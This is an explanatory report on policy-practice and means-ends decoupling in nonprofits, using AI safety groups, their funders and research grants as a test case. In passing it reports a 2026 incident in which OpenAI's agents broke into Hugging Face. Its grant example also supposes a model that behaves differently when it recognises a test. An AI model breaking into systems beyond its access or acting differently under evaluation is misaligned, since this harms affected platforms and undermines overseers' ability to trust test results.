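# Policy-practice and means-ends decoupling in mission-driven research nonprofits, with AI safety groups as the test case

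## The two gaps and the organizations they are used to describe

In organization theory, decoupling is a lasting disconnection between parts of an organization that its leaders present as linked, such as its policy and its daily work. Researchers distinguish two forms. In policy-practice decoupling, an organization adopts a policy or makes a commitment but does not carry it out. In means-ends decoupling, it carries out the policy, but the activity has little or no link to the goal. For example, a hospital has a policy-practice gap if it announces a surgical checklist that its surgeons do not use. It has a means-ends gap if the surgeons fill in the checklist before every operation but patients fare no better.

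AI safety groups are a hard case for this distinction. Here, an AI safety group is an independent nonprofit whose stated purpose is to reduce severe risks from AI. The term excludes companies that build AI and government institutes that test it, which have different commitments. Anyone can count the groups' papers, test reports and training courses. Their goal is to lower existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future prospects, and no instrument exists to measure that risk.

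### Structure for show and structure for work

Two Stanford sociologists, Meyer and Rowan, introduced the idea of decoupling in *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977). Earlier theory held that organizations have departments, job titles and written procedures because these coordinate complicated work. But field researchers kept finding broken rules and unimplemented decisions. This raised the question of why formal structure spreads if it often fails to guide the work.

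Meyer and Rowan argued that organizations adopt formal structures to gain legitimacy. The public, the professions, the courts and important backers expect a serious organization to have structures such as a personnel department, a safety programme or a research unit. An organization that has them looks rational and proper, so it attracts resources and tends to survive, whether or not the structures help with the work. Meyer and Rowan called these expectations myths because people take them for granted without checking their effect on results.

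Organizations keep their structure and their work apart when the structure expected of them conflicts with the work they actually do. General rules fit particular cases badly, and close inspection would only document the misfit. So managers delegate to professionals and leave them alone, goals become vague, and performance figures disappear. "Schools produce students, not learning," as Meyer and Rowan put it, and hospitals treat patients rather than cure them. A "logic of confidence" holds such an organization together: staff and outsiders assume that everyone is doing the job properly. Meyer and Rowan did not regard this as fraud. They thought mutual confidence might be the most reasonable way to get people's best efforts under such conditions, so a finding of decoupling is not by itself an accusation of bad faith.

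They also placed organizations on a continuum. At one end are producers whose output buyers can inspect. At the other, where they expected it most, are schools, government bureaucracies and research and development units, whose methods are ambiguous and whose output is hard to appraise. A customer can examine a car and a court can condemn it, but a high school graduate is harder to discredit. An organization's place on the continuum can change. By their account, American schools once gave specific training that outsiders judged strictly, and later offered loosely defined services that outsiders judged by certification. A research nonprofit is near the schools' end, and one that works on a catastrophe that has not happened is closer to that end than most.

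### From one gap to two

For decades, most researchers used "decoupling" to mean the gap between policy and practice. Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, argued that this habit had hidden a more common and more consequential gap between means and ends. They observed that growing demands for accountability and transparency had put organizations under pressure to bring practice into line with policy. An organization that follows its policies exactly may still have no clear link between its activities and its purpose. Bromley and Powell expected organizations that try to monitor this unclear link to develop more complex internal structures, reform perpetually and divert resources from their core goals.

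*Decoupling revisited* (Bromley, Hwang and Powell, 2012), a companion study of American charities, calls policy-practice decoupling "symbolic adoption" and means-ends decoupling "symbolic implementation". In symbolic adoption, an organization adopts a policy but does not put it into practice, because it lacks the will or the capacity. Symbolic implementation occurs when a practice becomes routine without clearly serving the core goal. Examples include recycling schemes and employee diversity programmes, which an organization may run well with little visible benefit to its main purpose.

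Haack and Schoeneborn (2014), in *Is Decoupling Becoming Decoupled from Institutional Theory?*, objected to using the same word for both gaps. They argued that symbolic adoption is a matter of legitimacy, whereas an ineffective method is a technical problem for people who study costs, performance and organizational design. They added that ends are not fixed, since organizations often discover their goals by looking at the means they already have. In reply, Wijen (2015), in *Coupling, Not Decoupling, Should Be Institutional Theory's Mantra*, pointed out that Meyer and Rowan had themselves written about structures that only appear to be rational means to desirable ends. The example of the hospital that treats patients without curing them supports him. Still, Haack and Schoeneborn have a point about the word's connotations, because "decoupling" suggests a façade and a method can fail without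 one.

### Where each gap lies

A mission-driven nonprofit makes a stated commitment, which leads to an activity, which produces an output such as a paper, an evaluation report or a trained researcher. The output is supposed to bring about an outcome, a change in the world. Between output and outcome, there may be intermediate effects that outsiders can observe, such as a developer changing a release decision. Policy-practice decoupling is a break near the start of this chain, where the promised work does not happen. Means-ends decoupling is a break later in the chain, between the work and the outcome.

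Two yes-or-no questions give four cases.

| | Goal advanced | Goal not advanced |
|---|---|---|
| **Commitment kept** | No gap | Means-ends decoupling |
| **Commitment not kept** | Policy-practice decoupling, although other work helped the goal | Policy-practice decoupling; the promised means had no trial |

The lower left cell is plausible, though it looks odd. Meyer and Rowan described staff who depart from the formal rules for practical reasons and so keep the work running smoothly. In the lower right cell, the organization does not do what it promised and the goal gets no nearer, so an observer cannot tell from the failure whether the promised work would have succeeded.

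Suppose a foundation wants to reduce existential risk, so it pays a nonprofit to produce twelve evaluation reports in a year, each on whether a new AI model has dangerous abilities. The commitment is to produce twelve reports, the activity is testing the models, the output is the reports, and the outcome is lower risk.

If the nonprofit delivers only four reports while its website still describes a monthly evaluation programme, that is policy-practice decoupling, provided the shortfall lasts. Falling behind in spring and catching up by autumn would not count. The cause could be lack of will, if staff drift to projects they prefer, or lack of capacity, if developers refuse access to their models. The four reports might still do some good, which would put the case in the lower left cell.

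Now suppose all twelve reports appear on time and no one uses them. Developers do not read them, officials do not cite them, and other researchers do not build on them. The nonprofit has done what it promised, and a funder who counts reports will be satisfied, but the output has not led to the next step in the chain.

In the last variant, the nonprofit publishes the twelve reports, and after reading one of them a company postpones a release by three months and adds a safeguard. People outside the nonprofit can check this intermediate effect, but not whether existential risk fell. It fell only if the model was dangerous in a way that bears on catastrophe and the safeguard dealt with the danger. Even then, a competitor might have released an equally dangerous model in the meantime, or the company might have postponed anyway. The counterfactual effect of the reports is the difference between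 what happened and what would have happened without the nonprofit, and nobody can observe the second. For this variant, therefore, nobody can fill in the table's entry on whether the goal advanced.

The wording of the commitment also matters. If the nonprofit promised twelve reports, it kept its promise in the last two variants. If it promised its donors a measurable fall in risk, it could not show that it had kept its promise, and the argument becomes one about broken promises rather than means and ends. Most of what follows assumes that the commitment was to do the work.

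### Two readings of the means-ends gap

The literature gives two different answers about what an observer should say when the link between work and goal is unknown, mostly without noting the difference.

Some definitions of means-ends decoupling require that the goal go unmet. Wijen (2014), in *Means versus Ends in Opaque Institutional Fields*, wrote of organizations that comply with a standard while "not achieving the goals" its creators intended. Haack and Schoeneborn, despite their doubts about the term, defined it in the same way: the organization complies with a policy "but fails to achieve the envisaged goals". For Bromley and colleagues, it is enough that a practice's contribution to the organization's primary goals "may be tenuous or opaque at best". Their definition therefore covers weak contributions as well as contributions that observers cannot see, which could be large.

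On the causal reading, means-ends decoupling exists only where the work in fact fails to advance the goal. On the evidential reading, it exists wherever no link between the work and the goal has been shown. These labels are this report's own, and they draw a sharper distinction than the source texts do. The phrase from Bromley and colleagues covers weak links as well as hidden ones, and Wijen allows for goals that adopters "barely" achieve. None of these writers set out to choose between the readings.

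The choice of reading makes no difference for the nonprofit with four reports, because its gap is between policy and practice. The twelve unused reports count as means-ends decoupling on both readings, unless they had some effect by a route nobody planned. The readings differ on the postponed release. On the causal reading, whether the case is decoupled depends on a fact about risk that no one can observe, so an honest observer has to leave the verdict open. On the evidential reading, it depends on how much of the causal chain someone has to demonstrate. The nonprofit passes if a changed decision is enough. If the demonstration has to reach existential risk itself, the nonprofit fails, and so does every other organization in its field, including any that has prevented a disaster. Which reading is better is disputed, and much of the disagreement about AI safety groups stems from that dispute.

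The texts also differ on the smaller point of whose goal counts. Bromley and colleagues measure a practice against the core goal of the organization that adopts it, whereas Wijen measures it against the goal of the people who designed the rule. These goals are nearly the same for an AI safety group, because it exists to pursue the aim that its programmes serve, but they can differ widely for a company. A safety policy may achieve what its drafters wanted while doing little for a developer's sales, or it may help sales without achieving what they wanted. This is one reason a verdict on a company's safety policy does not carry over to a nonprofit.

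### What AI safety groups do and who pays for it

Campos and Schiff, in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, trace the field to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for AI. The institute first aimed to speed up the arrival of human-level AI. It turned to the dangers in 2005, after its staff concluded that a superintelligent system could do great harm, even cause extinction. For years the field was small and mostly theoretical. Larger donors arrived from 2015 on, and much of the effort moved towards policy after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022.

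The groups' work today falls roughly into four kinds:

- technical research, for instance on how to interpret what happens inside a model or how to keep its behaviour within human intentions
- evaluations, in which outside testers examine companies' models for dangerous abilities or conduct
- training, such as the SERI MATS programme, which pairs newcomers with experienced mentors for six months
- policy work, from research on regulation and independent audits to public campaigns for a pause in AI development

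Many groups do more than one of these, and some also pass money on to others. Redwood Research, a technical nonprofit, investigated the 2026 breach in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Stan (2026) reports in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that Redwood runs on a $36 million grant from the grantmaker Coefficient Giving.

Coefficient Giving, known as Open Philanthropy until late 2025, has long been the field's dominant funder. Campos and Schiff count $330 million in AI risk grants that it had made by 2023. Its money comes mainly from the fortune of Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. Observer's *How A.I.'s Most Powerful Backers Are Preparing for Its Consequences* (2026) also lists Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, among the donors who fund research on whether advanced AI could threaten humanity.

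Current totals for AI safety funding are hard to establish. Forbes India's *Change agents* reports that Moskovitz and Tuna gave more than $600 million in fiscal 2025, but that sum covers all their causes, and the largest share of their giving to date has gone to global health. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* puts Coefficient Giving's 2025 total at around $1 billion, but could not determine how much went to AI safety through grants the funder did not publish. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), the version on that funding platform, warns that many of its figures are best guesses and that some money may be counted twice. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, a smaller source, recommended grants to 89 organizations in 2025, with 86% of the funding for AI, according to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*.

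Money also comes from the AI companies and their owners. The OpenAI Foundation, which holds about a quarter of OpenAI, plans to spend at least $1 billion in 2026, according to Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation's $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026). That budget covers life sciences, jobs and community programmes as well as "AI resilience", so not all of it should be counted as AI safety funding. Anthropic has pledged 5% of its shares to charity, and its seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their equity, according to KQED's *Anthropic's Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*. Stan ties the field's next wave of funding to the AI companies' stock market listings.

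"Independent" needs a qualification, because some of the groups that examine AI companies may come to depend on proceeds from those companies' shares. Moskovitz invested in Anthropic in 2021. He and Tuna moved the stake, worth an estimated $500 million in November 2025, into a nonprofit vehicle. Tuna told Forbes India that they did so partly to "dispel any perception of conflict of interest". Such ties affect a group's incentives, but its commitments remain separate from the company's, so OpenAI breaking a promise would not mean that Redwood Research had broken one.

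### Why the outcome is hard to observe

Campos and Schiff point out that AI safety funders lack the kind of measures an environmental charity can look up, such as carbon dioxide emissions, water quality or the number of species in a wood. Extinction would happen only once and could not be undone, so there are no past cases from which to learn which precautions work. If no catastrophe comes, that outcome is equally consistent with good safety work and with a danger that was never serious. Funders therefore rely on indirect indicators, which they choose according to their prior views of how AI will develop. Two funders with different forecasts can disagree about whether the same project is succeeding. Organization theorists use the term "opacity" for fields in which practices, causes and results are this hard to observe, connect or measure.

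Counterfactuals add to the difficulty. In Campos and Schiff's example, Alice receives a grant for research that ten other teams are also pursuing. Her results are real, but if the other teams would have found them anyway, her grant changed little.

People can disagree even about whether work helped or harmed its goal. In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave $30 million to OpenAI, then a nonprofit. Critics within the field say the money helped OpenAI succeed and sped up AI development, which in their view raised the risk. Defenders say OpenAI would have found the money elsewhere, and that the grant may have given Open Philanthropy some influence over OpenAI's approach to safety. The table's column for goals not advanced must therefore include work that made matters worse as well as work that had no effect.

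Apart from the nature of the problem, funders have limited time to evaluate applications. In *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025*, the blogger thezvi (2025), a three-time recommender for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, wrote that he had worked well beyond the required hours in 2024 and 2025 and still could not seriously investigate all the promising applications. He relied substantially on heuristics and advised anyone considering a large donation to do their own research.

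## Why carrying out a policy faithfully can miss its goal

The mutual confidence that Meyer and Rowan described protects an unused policy only as long as outsiders do not look closely. Boxenbaum and Jonsson point out in *Isomorphism, Diffusion and Decoupling* (2017) that an organization with such a policy therefore tries to avoid scrutiny or at least control it.

In *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, Bromley and Powell describe accountability pressure that is spreading to more and more areas, from protecting the environment to maintaining employee morale. An organization that ignores its own policy under this pressure risks its reputation and income, so it carries the policy out.

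Inspection can make an organization carry out a policy, but it does not make the policy suitable. In Boxenbaum and Jonsson's summary, organizations decouple for two reasons: the structure that society expects may be inefficient for them, or several expectations may contradict each other. Inspection removes neither problem. An organization that once kept an unsuitable policy on paper and got on with its work now has to carry out that policy, so the gap between policy and practice becomes a gap between means and ends.

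A strategic plan sets out an organization's goals and how it will reach them within a fixed period. Foundations, donors and government agencies often require one as a condition of funding, as Bromley and colleagues note. If a homeless shelter writes a plan for its application and then puts it in a drawer, there is a gap between policy and practice. If the foundation begins to ask for quarterly progress reports, the director will hold the planning meetings and collect the figures, which closes the gap. The planning may help more people find homes, or it may hinder that goal by taking up hours that the staff would have spent looking for flats.

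### The conditions for each gap

The review *From Policy-Practice to Means-Ends Decoupling in Organizations*, which covers research published between 2000 and 2021, lists the conditions that scholars associate with each gap. Together with what Bromley and colleagues add about charities, they come to this:

- A policy-practice gap is likely where nobody evaluates the work, monitors it or punishes a lapse, and where the organization lacks the will or the capacity to do what it has announced.
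- A means-ends gap is likely where outsiders do monitor and punish, the organization has the resources to comply, demands come from several directions, and the link between the activity and the outcome is unclear.

Part of the second entry is true by definition, since an organization that does not comply cannot have a pure means-ends gap. Only the monitoring, the organization's capacity, the competing demands and the unclear link could predict anything.

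Bromley and colleagues expect that charities will adopt a new management tool in name only if they lack the skills to use it. Charities with the skills may make the tool routine but still fail to fit it to their existing identity and priorities. A charity can therefore move from policy-practice decoupling to means-ends decoupling by becoming more competent, for instance by hiring a manager who knows how to run a planning process.

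Bromley and Powell expect three consequences, all of which follow from trying to monitor an unclear link between means and ends. One is that an organization's internal structure becomes more complex, because somebody has to do the monitoring. Bromley and colleagues cite the accounting scholar Michael Power, who regarded new audit committees, internal auditors and audit officers as a first sign of decoupling. A separate unit carries out the audits, so policy and practice match, but that unit is only loosely connected to the main work.

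Another consequence is perpetual reform. If the shelter cannot tell whether its planning system helps, the next director can make as good a case for a new system as the last director made for the current one, and the new system will be just as hard to judge. The remaining consequence is that measurement and reform divert staff and money from core goals.

None of these costs proves that the monitoring was a mistake. An evaluation unit may find that a programme does not work, and the organization may then drop it. Bromley and Powell base their claim that the means-ends gap has become more common than the policy-practice gap on a review and critique of existing research. Confirming it would require counting both gaps across comparable organizations.

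### How opacity makes compliance difficult

Bromley and Powell treat the unclear link between means and ends as an existing condition. Wijen asked in 2014 what makes the link unclear and what happens when rule-makers respond to the problem. His cases are voluntary sustainability standards, the schemes behind labels for fair-trade coffee, certified timber or responsibly caught fish. Shoppers cannot tell from a banana how the grower treated the workers, so they rely on a label. Companies that choose to join a scheme accept the rules of the organization behind the label and gain access to buyers who care about the label.

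Wijen breaks the opacity of such a field into three parts.

Causal complexity means that many people and factors affect one another, often with effects out of proportion to their causes. Poverty, for example, has economic, social, political and historical causes, and its effects feed back into them. A farmer who joins a scheme may not know which practices matter or what will happen if they change one. Learning by trial and error is slow because there are too many combinations to try.

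Practice multiplicity means that many ways of working exist side by side. A farmer who wants to learn by copying neighbours then cannot tell whom to copy, and may pick up a practice that breaks the rules.

Behavioural invisibility means that outsiders cannot see what a farm does, especially if it is remote or little known. A company that would save money by ignoring the rules can then pretend to follow them.

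These features leave adopters short of attention, knowledge and motivation, which Wijen calls barriers to compliance. Rule-makers answer each shortage with a different inducement.

Rule-makers address inattention by writing concrete, uniform rules. A farmer can learn little from an instruction to "promote social equity", so Fairtrade International specifies no child labour, no forced labour, access to collective bargaining and adequate safety conditions, among other things. Rule-makers address weak motivation with incentives, such as a higher price for labelled goods, backed by monitoring and the threat of losing the label. They need both because a more valuable label also gives producers more reason to fake compliance. The Fair Labor Association, which certifies clothing and shoe producers, has sent outside auditors on unannounced visits for this reason. Rule-makers address ignorance by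 spreading "best practices", as the coffee label UTZ Certified did when it gave farmers technical advice on productivity and quality. Auditing is also easier when everyone uses the same methods.

So far, Wijen has explained how to close a policy-practice gap. He expects schemes in opaque fields to get little real compliance without the inducements he describes.

### Why compliance can defeat the goal

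The same inducements can also keep a policy from achieving its goal once people follow it. Wijen's main example is Fairtrade's ban on child labour, a concrete, uniform rule that an auditor can check. But he quotes critics of Fairtrade who reported that many small farmers thought enforcement risked reducing their family's income, which would give their children less chance of going to school. A farm could follow the rule fully and leave the children the rule was meant to protect worse off.

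Wijen gives three reasons why a policy can be carried out faithfully and still miss its goal. One is that a rule deals with a single factor in a web of causes, so it can solve one problem and create another. A rule about child labor, for example, deals with the child's work but not the family's need for the income. Fairtrade's requirement that small farmers join cooperatives could go wrong in the same way. It was meant to strengthen their bargaining position, but critics said it had worsened exploitation by traditional cocoa bosses.

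A uniform rule also ignores differences that exist for good reason. Producers with middle incomes may manage without their children's work, while the poorest may not. A Cameroonian farmer in the critics' report saw such work as household chores, not abuse. Conditions also change over time. A fixed fishing quota may suit one season and fail the next because fish migrate.

Finally, strict rules prevent adopters from using what they know. A farmer or local manager may have found a better way to reach the goal than the rule-maker imagined, but that knowledge goes unused if the scheme rewards only the prescribed method.

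The evidence in the child-labour case is thin, because the farmers described a risk and Wijen gives no figures for how many children lost schooling. Whether the ban failed also depends on the goal. If the aim is that no child should work on a certified farm, a well-enforced ban achieves it. But the ban fails Fairtrade's broader mission of helping producers to combat poverty if the farmers are right about its effect on family income. The example shows that a rule can be obeyed and still do harm, but it doesn't show how often that happens.

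### A trade-off between remedies

Wijen writes in a footnote that steps to close the policy-practice gap tend to widen the means-ends gap, and vice versa. But he denies that an organization with less of one gap must have more of the other. It can have both gaps or neither. A rule-maker who tightens the rules gets more compliance but may get less of the intended result. Looser rules allow better methods, but they also let organizations pretend to comply.

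Suppose, using invented figures, that a label covers 100 farms. Under loose rules, 50 comply, and 40 of those improve their workers' lives because they can adapt the measures to local conditions. Under strict rules, 90 comply, but the standard measures help workers on only 30. The number of farms that ignore the rules falls from 50 to 10, but the number that comply without helping their workers rises from 10 to 60. The label is now a more accurate sign of compliance, but workers benefit on 10 fewer farms.

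Now suppose that the strict measures help on 60 of the 90 farms. The number of farms that comply without benefit still rises from 10 to 30, but more workers are better off than under the loose rules. A wider means-ends gap can therefore accompany more progress towards the goal. Which case is realistic depends on the field, and Wijen's conceptual paper does not settle it. Of the studies of sustainability standards that he cites, some found a positive effect, others a modest one, and others none or a negative one.

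He also limits the argument to opaque fields. He contrasts these with competitive sport, where a few rules suffice and strict drug tests need not get in the way of fair play, because officials can see most of what matters.

Wijen proposes three ways to reduce the trade-off, and does not claim that any of them removes it.

His first proposal is that rule-makers think through side effects before they set a rule. They can map how the people and factors in a region affect one another, then compare options using simulations or written scenarios. In a very poor region, this might lead them to limit children's hours and tasks and require the employer to provide schooling, instead of banning the work outright. But the method requires some knowledge of causes, which an opaque field lacks. It will catch foreseeable side effects, such as a loss of family income, more reliably than surprising ones.

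Wijen also wants adopters to take on the goal as their own. A scheme can select applicants who already endorse its aims, train them regularly and bring them together to compare experiences, as some standards do through farmers' clubs. Adopters who want the result need fewer rules and can have more freedom to depart from standard methods. Wijen concedes that it would be naive to expect a company that joined purely for gain to come to believe in the goal.

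The last proposal combines a few principles that apply to everyone with separate versions of the standard for different settings. A small fishery with few records in a developing country might follow one version, and a large cooperative with good data another. Wijen cites the coffee standard that Conservation International and Starbucks developed through field experiments in the countries concerned. Those experiments revealed local farming methods that head office would have missed.

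### From farms to research grants

Wijen lists academic research among the opaque fields where his argument should apply, but does not work out the case. A research grant fits the outline of the model quite well, with the funder as rule-maker and the grantee as adopter.

| Part of the model | Sustainability standard | Research grant |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-maker | Organization behind the label | Foundation or other funder |
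| Adopter | Farm or company | Nonprofit that receives the money |
| Causal complexity | Poverty has many interacting causes | A finding has effects only through other people's decisions |
| Practice multiplicity | Farms work under different conditions | Teams use methods that are hard to compare |
| Behavioural invisibility | Buyers cannot see how a farm treats its workers | The funder cannot see how carefully a team worked |
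| Uniform rules | Ban on child labour | Fixed deliverables and deadlines |
| Incentives | Higher price, or loss of the label | Renewal, or loss of funding |
| Best practices | Technical advice to farmers | Prescribed methods and report templates |

In the earlier example, a foundation wants twelve evaluation reports a year. If a previous grantee delivered only four, the foundation might respond by requiring one report a month, a standard set of tests and a common template, and by releasing each payment on delivery.

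In March the nonprofit's staff notice that one model behaves differently when it appears to recognise a test. Finding out why would take three months and leave no time for the three reports due under the grant, so they write the reports instead. At the end of the year the foundation has twelve documents and no sign of a policy-practice gap, but the staff have not done the most useful piece of work. With an unrestricted grant they could have followed up the finding. They could also have drifted into work that interested them but helped nobody, a risk the strict terms were meant to control.

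The comparison with farms fails in several ways, however. For one, grantees often write the proposal themselves, so the deliverables come from the people who know the work best. The funder chooses among plans and holds grantees to the one it chose. This weakens Wijen's point about uniform rules made at a distance, but his point about time still applies, because a plan written in January can be out of date by June whoever wrote it.

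Self-written proposals may also be less varied than they look. Boxenbaum and Jonsson summarise an older theory that organizations grow alike for three reasons: pressure from those who control resources, imitation of successful peers under uncertainty, and shared professional standards. All three could affect grant applicants. A nonprofit unsure of what works has good reason to study what the funder backed last year and propose something similar. Proposals would then become alike without any written rule, and a more flexible grant agreement would do little to change that.

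A larger difference is that the grantee may share the funder's goal. The incentives and audits Wijen describes exist because a company wants profit or market access, while the label's founders want clean rivers or decent wages. A nonprofit whose staff took the job to serve the cause already has what his second remedy is meant to produce. Its funder has less need for strict rules and so less reason to accept their side effects. The staff also want to keep their salaries and want their organization to survive, so their interests do not fully match the funder's.

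But a shared goal does not reduce causal complexity. Funder and grantee can hold the same mistaken view of how the work will help, and their agreement makes it less likely that either will question it. A means-ends gap can then arise without rigid rules or deception. Wijen's argument does not cover this case, because he attributes the harm to inducements to comply. His model is therefore a better guide to standardized grants with tight deliverables than to general support for an organization whose members believe in its mission. How closely AI safety funding resembles either is an empirical question.

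### Whether the second gap is decoupling at all

In their commentary, Haack and Schoeneborn object to using "decoupling" for both the policy-practice gap and the means-ends gap. They assign ineffective methods to contingency theory, a separate tradition that explains performance by how well an organization's internal arrangements fit its surroundings. If researchers call every such failure "decoupling", the term becomes vaguer and their findings harder to compare.

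They also consider the two ideas fundamentally incompatible. As they read Meyer and Rowan, policy-practice decoupling belongs to a tradition in which people create social reality through shared meanings, while the idea that means can be ineffective belongs to one that looks for objective cause and effect. In the first tradition, goals are "moving targets", so there is no fixed goal that the means could fail to achieve.

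Their remaining objection is that Wijen's trade-off treats a changing process as fixed. When a company publicly promises more than it does, critics can hold it to its words. The company may then have to revise its goals and change its practice, which brings it closer to the promise. On this view, a policy-practice gap can be a stage on the way to real change, and someone who studied the company too early would see only hypocrisy.

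Wijen answered that the two traditions can be combined and that his critics had not shown otherwise. Policy-practice decoupling can be described in terms of cause and effect, as adopters failing to follow rules that the rule-makers believe are effective. He called it "outrageous" to suggest that scholars of institutions should study failed adoption and leave solutions to others. He conceded that symbolic adoption may become real and that repeated contact can bring interpretations closer, but he doubted that they would ever fully converge in an opaque field, where the same rule can be read in too many ways. Interests can also differ permanently. A company that joined a scheme to gain market access will still dislike paying for pollution controls after years of dialogue.

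The charge of incompatible assumptions is the weakest of the three. People create and revise their goals, but they often can't control whether they reach them. A charity's decision to fight malaria, for example, does not affect whether the nets work. Haack and Schoeneborn's appeal to the purity of the original idea does not help them much either. They admit that the idea contained this kind of tension from the start, and Bromley and colleagues quote Meyer and Rowan's description of loosely linked organizations, which includes decisions that "if implemented have uncertain consequences".

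The objection that means-ends decoupling just relabels ineffectiveness is stronger. If a clinic tries a new treatment, sees it fail and drops it, calling that decoupling adds nothing to calling it ineffective. The term is useful for a narrower case, in which an activity continues because it satisfies funders, auditors or colleagues, whether or not it serves the goal. Wijen's trade-off describes one way this can happen, since a farm that keeps its label by obeying a harmful rule has no reason to stop. A poor result is therefore not enough to show means-ends decoupling. An observer would also want to know what keeps the activity going and whether evidence of failure would end it.

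An organization's goals can change, so anyone who claims to have found a means-ends gap has to say which goal they are measuring against, and as of what date. It would be absurd to fault the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's later work on the dangers of AI for not serving its founding aim. But suppose a nonprofit sets out to reduce existential risk, finds that its reports change nobody's decisions, and then announces that its purpose was always to inform public debate. It would have no gap when measured against the new goal, even though its work hadn't changed.

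## What field studies of the two gaps have found

Field researchers have often compared what an organization announces with what its staff do, which is enough to find a policy-practice gap. They have checked much less often whether the work achieved its goal, even where they could have found out.

### Strategic plans in Californian charities

Bromley and colleagues drew a random sample from the 7,106 charities operating in ten counties around San Francisco Bay in 2000. They contacted 264 and interviewed the leaders of 200, typically for 90 to 150 minutes. About half of these charities had annual budgets below $200,000, although some spent tens of millions. Because the sample was random, the results describe the region's charities in general.

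Ninety-three leaders said their charity had a strategic plan or was writing its first. The researchers excluded 13 of these charities because the director knew too little about the plan or would not say enough about it, leaving 80.

They found symbolic adoption in 24 of the 80 charities (30%). Some directors could not find the plan or remember what was in it. The head of a youth centre thought the plan was helpful "because it's what other people want". Others had meant to use theirs. The leader of an infertility support group described long discussions that ended in what she thought were decisions, until the group realised that it could not afford to hire anyone to carry them out. The true share of unused plans may be higher than 30%, since a director who cannot describe the plan is quite likely not to use it. If none of the 13 dropped charities used their plans, the share would be 40%.

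In 49 charities (61%), planning had become part of the routine. One director compared it to painting the Golden Gate Bridge, a job that never ends. Bromley and colleagues classed these charities as cases of symbolic implementation, their term for means-ends decoupling. (The coding allowed a charity to fall into both groups or neither.)

The researchers coded each of the 49 charities by whether planning had changed its daily work. They did not find that the charities had fed fewer people or taught fewer children than they should have. They called the result symbolic because the leaders did not know for certain whether planning helped them achieve their mission, and because they thought planning methods were too weakly developed for anyone to show that it did. "Symbolic" here means that a practice sends a signal to an audience, and they stressed that it need not be superficial.

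The 61% figure therefore supports a claim about means-ends decoupling only on the evidential reading. On the causal reading, the number of decoupled charities could be anywhere from none to all 49. Any charity that made planning routine would also have received the label, whether or not its planning was useful. The figure is approximate, because two coders classifying the same interviews agreed on how a charity used its plan only 74% of the time.

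Outside demands and pressing practical needs, often a funder's requirement, prompted 88% of the plans that went unused and 90% of those that became routine. Such pressure therefore helps explain why charities write plans, but not which charities use them. People other than the director and the board took part in planning in 90% of the charities where it became routine, compared with 67% of those where it did not. Eleven of the 49 directors in the routine group regarded planning as a normal tool of management, compared with one of the 24 in the other group.

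Bromley and colleagues used qualitative comparative analysis, which looks for combinations of conditions in samples too small for ordinary statistics. One typical combination among unused plans was a new director who planned without involving the staff, which covered 21% of those cases. They caution that such combinations are associations and do not prove causes. If the pattern holds, a director who involves staff in the planning makes the plan more likely to be used.

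### What charities say about themselves

A charity's own account of its management can also be wrong. In *Decoupling Under Scrutiny*, Brandtner (2021) compared what nonprofits in a large American metropolitan area said about their management practices in a survey with five million words from their websites. Professionalism and evaluation kept organizations from exaggerating, but mismatches were still frequent. Some organizations publicly displayed management practices that did not match their survey answers, while others, influenced by charity ratings, played down practices they had.

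A count of mismatches therefore includes cases that are not broken promises, such as a charity that evaluates its programmes but does not mention this on its website. The charity is inconsistent, but it has not misled anyone to its own advantage.

Brandtner also found that displays of good management were especially common among organizations with tangible missions. This fits poorly with the expectation, which goes back to Meyer and Rowan, that decoupling is more common where outsiders can't easily judge the work. The finding doesn't overturn their argument, because it concerns only talk about management, but it is a reason not to assume that a group with a remote or abstract goal must be exaggerating more than a food bank does.

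The survey answers are self-reports, so a director who exaggerated equally to the public and to the researcher would look consistent. The comparison also does not measure whether an organization met its goals, since a charity could describe its planning accurately in both places and still fail the people it serves.

Some nonprofits break rules openly and defend doing so. Dick and Coule (2020), in *Non-Conformance with Regulatory Codes in the Non-Profit Sector*, studied two charities that departed from codes of practice. The study focused on codes that organizations adopt, carry out and have inspected, but that tend not to produce their intended outcomes. Staff had developed explanations for their departures that answered the criticism they expected. To take an invented example, a hostel might skip a prescribed intake interview and explain that the questions drive away the people who most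 need a bed.

If the hostel's explanation is true, a charity of this kind belongs in the lower left cell of the earlier table, where the organization does not follow the policy but the goal advances anyway. Dick and Coule describe the result as a "discursive coupling" of means and ends, meaning that people link the two in how they account for what they do. Athanasopoulou, Marti and colleagues (2024), in *How Companies Restrain Means–Ends Decoupling*, later summarized the study as showing that charities are more likely to reach their ends when they can justify breaking a dysfunctional rule. That is a stronger claim, because a good justification may persuade a regulator without showing that more people got a bed. The study covered only two charities, so it can't show how common such departures are.

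### Deliberate and unplanned gaps in companies

When an organization breaks its own policy, its leaders may still have meant to follow it, although critics often infer that they never did. The best evidence against drawing that inference in every case comes from business. In *Faking It or Muddling Through?*, Crilly, Zollo and Hansen (2012) studied policies on corporate social responsibility (CSR), which is what a company does for society and the environment beyond its legal and commercial obligations. Between late 2005 and early 2007, they held 169 interviews with executives of 17 multinational companies and 190 with outsiders such as activists, regulators and unions. They put the companies in groups of two or three. Companies in the same group matched in industry, size and geographic reach but differed in how well they carried out their policies.

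The companies made similar public commitments. All 17 had a published ethical code and a mission statement that mentioned benefits to society. Sixteen had joined the United Nations Global Compact, whose members agree to a list of responsible practices that the Compact does not certify. The one company that had not joined had a strong record of implementation.

The researchers judged practice by combining scores from three rating agencies with interviews and company documents. They looked at whether social goals affected performance targets, managers' appraisals, strategic decisions and daily operations. By this standard, seven companies had carried out their policies consistently, five partly and five poorly. The researchers had chosen the companies for contrast, so these numbers do not measure how common decoupling is in business.

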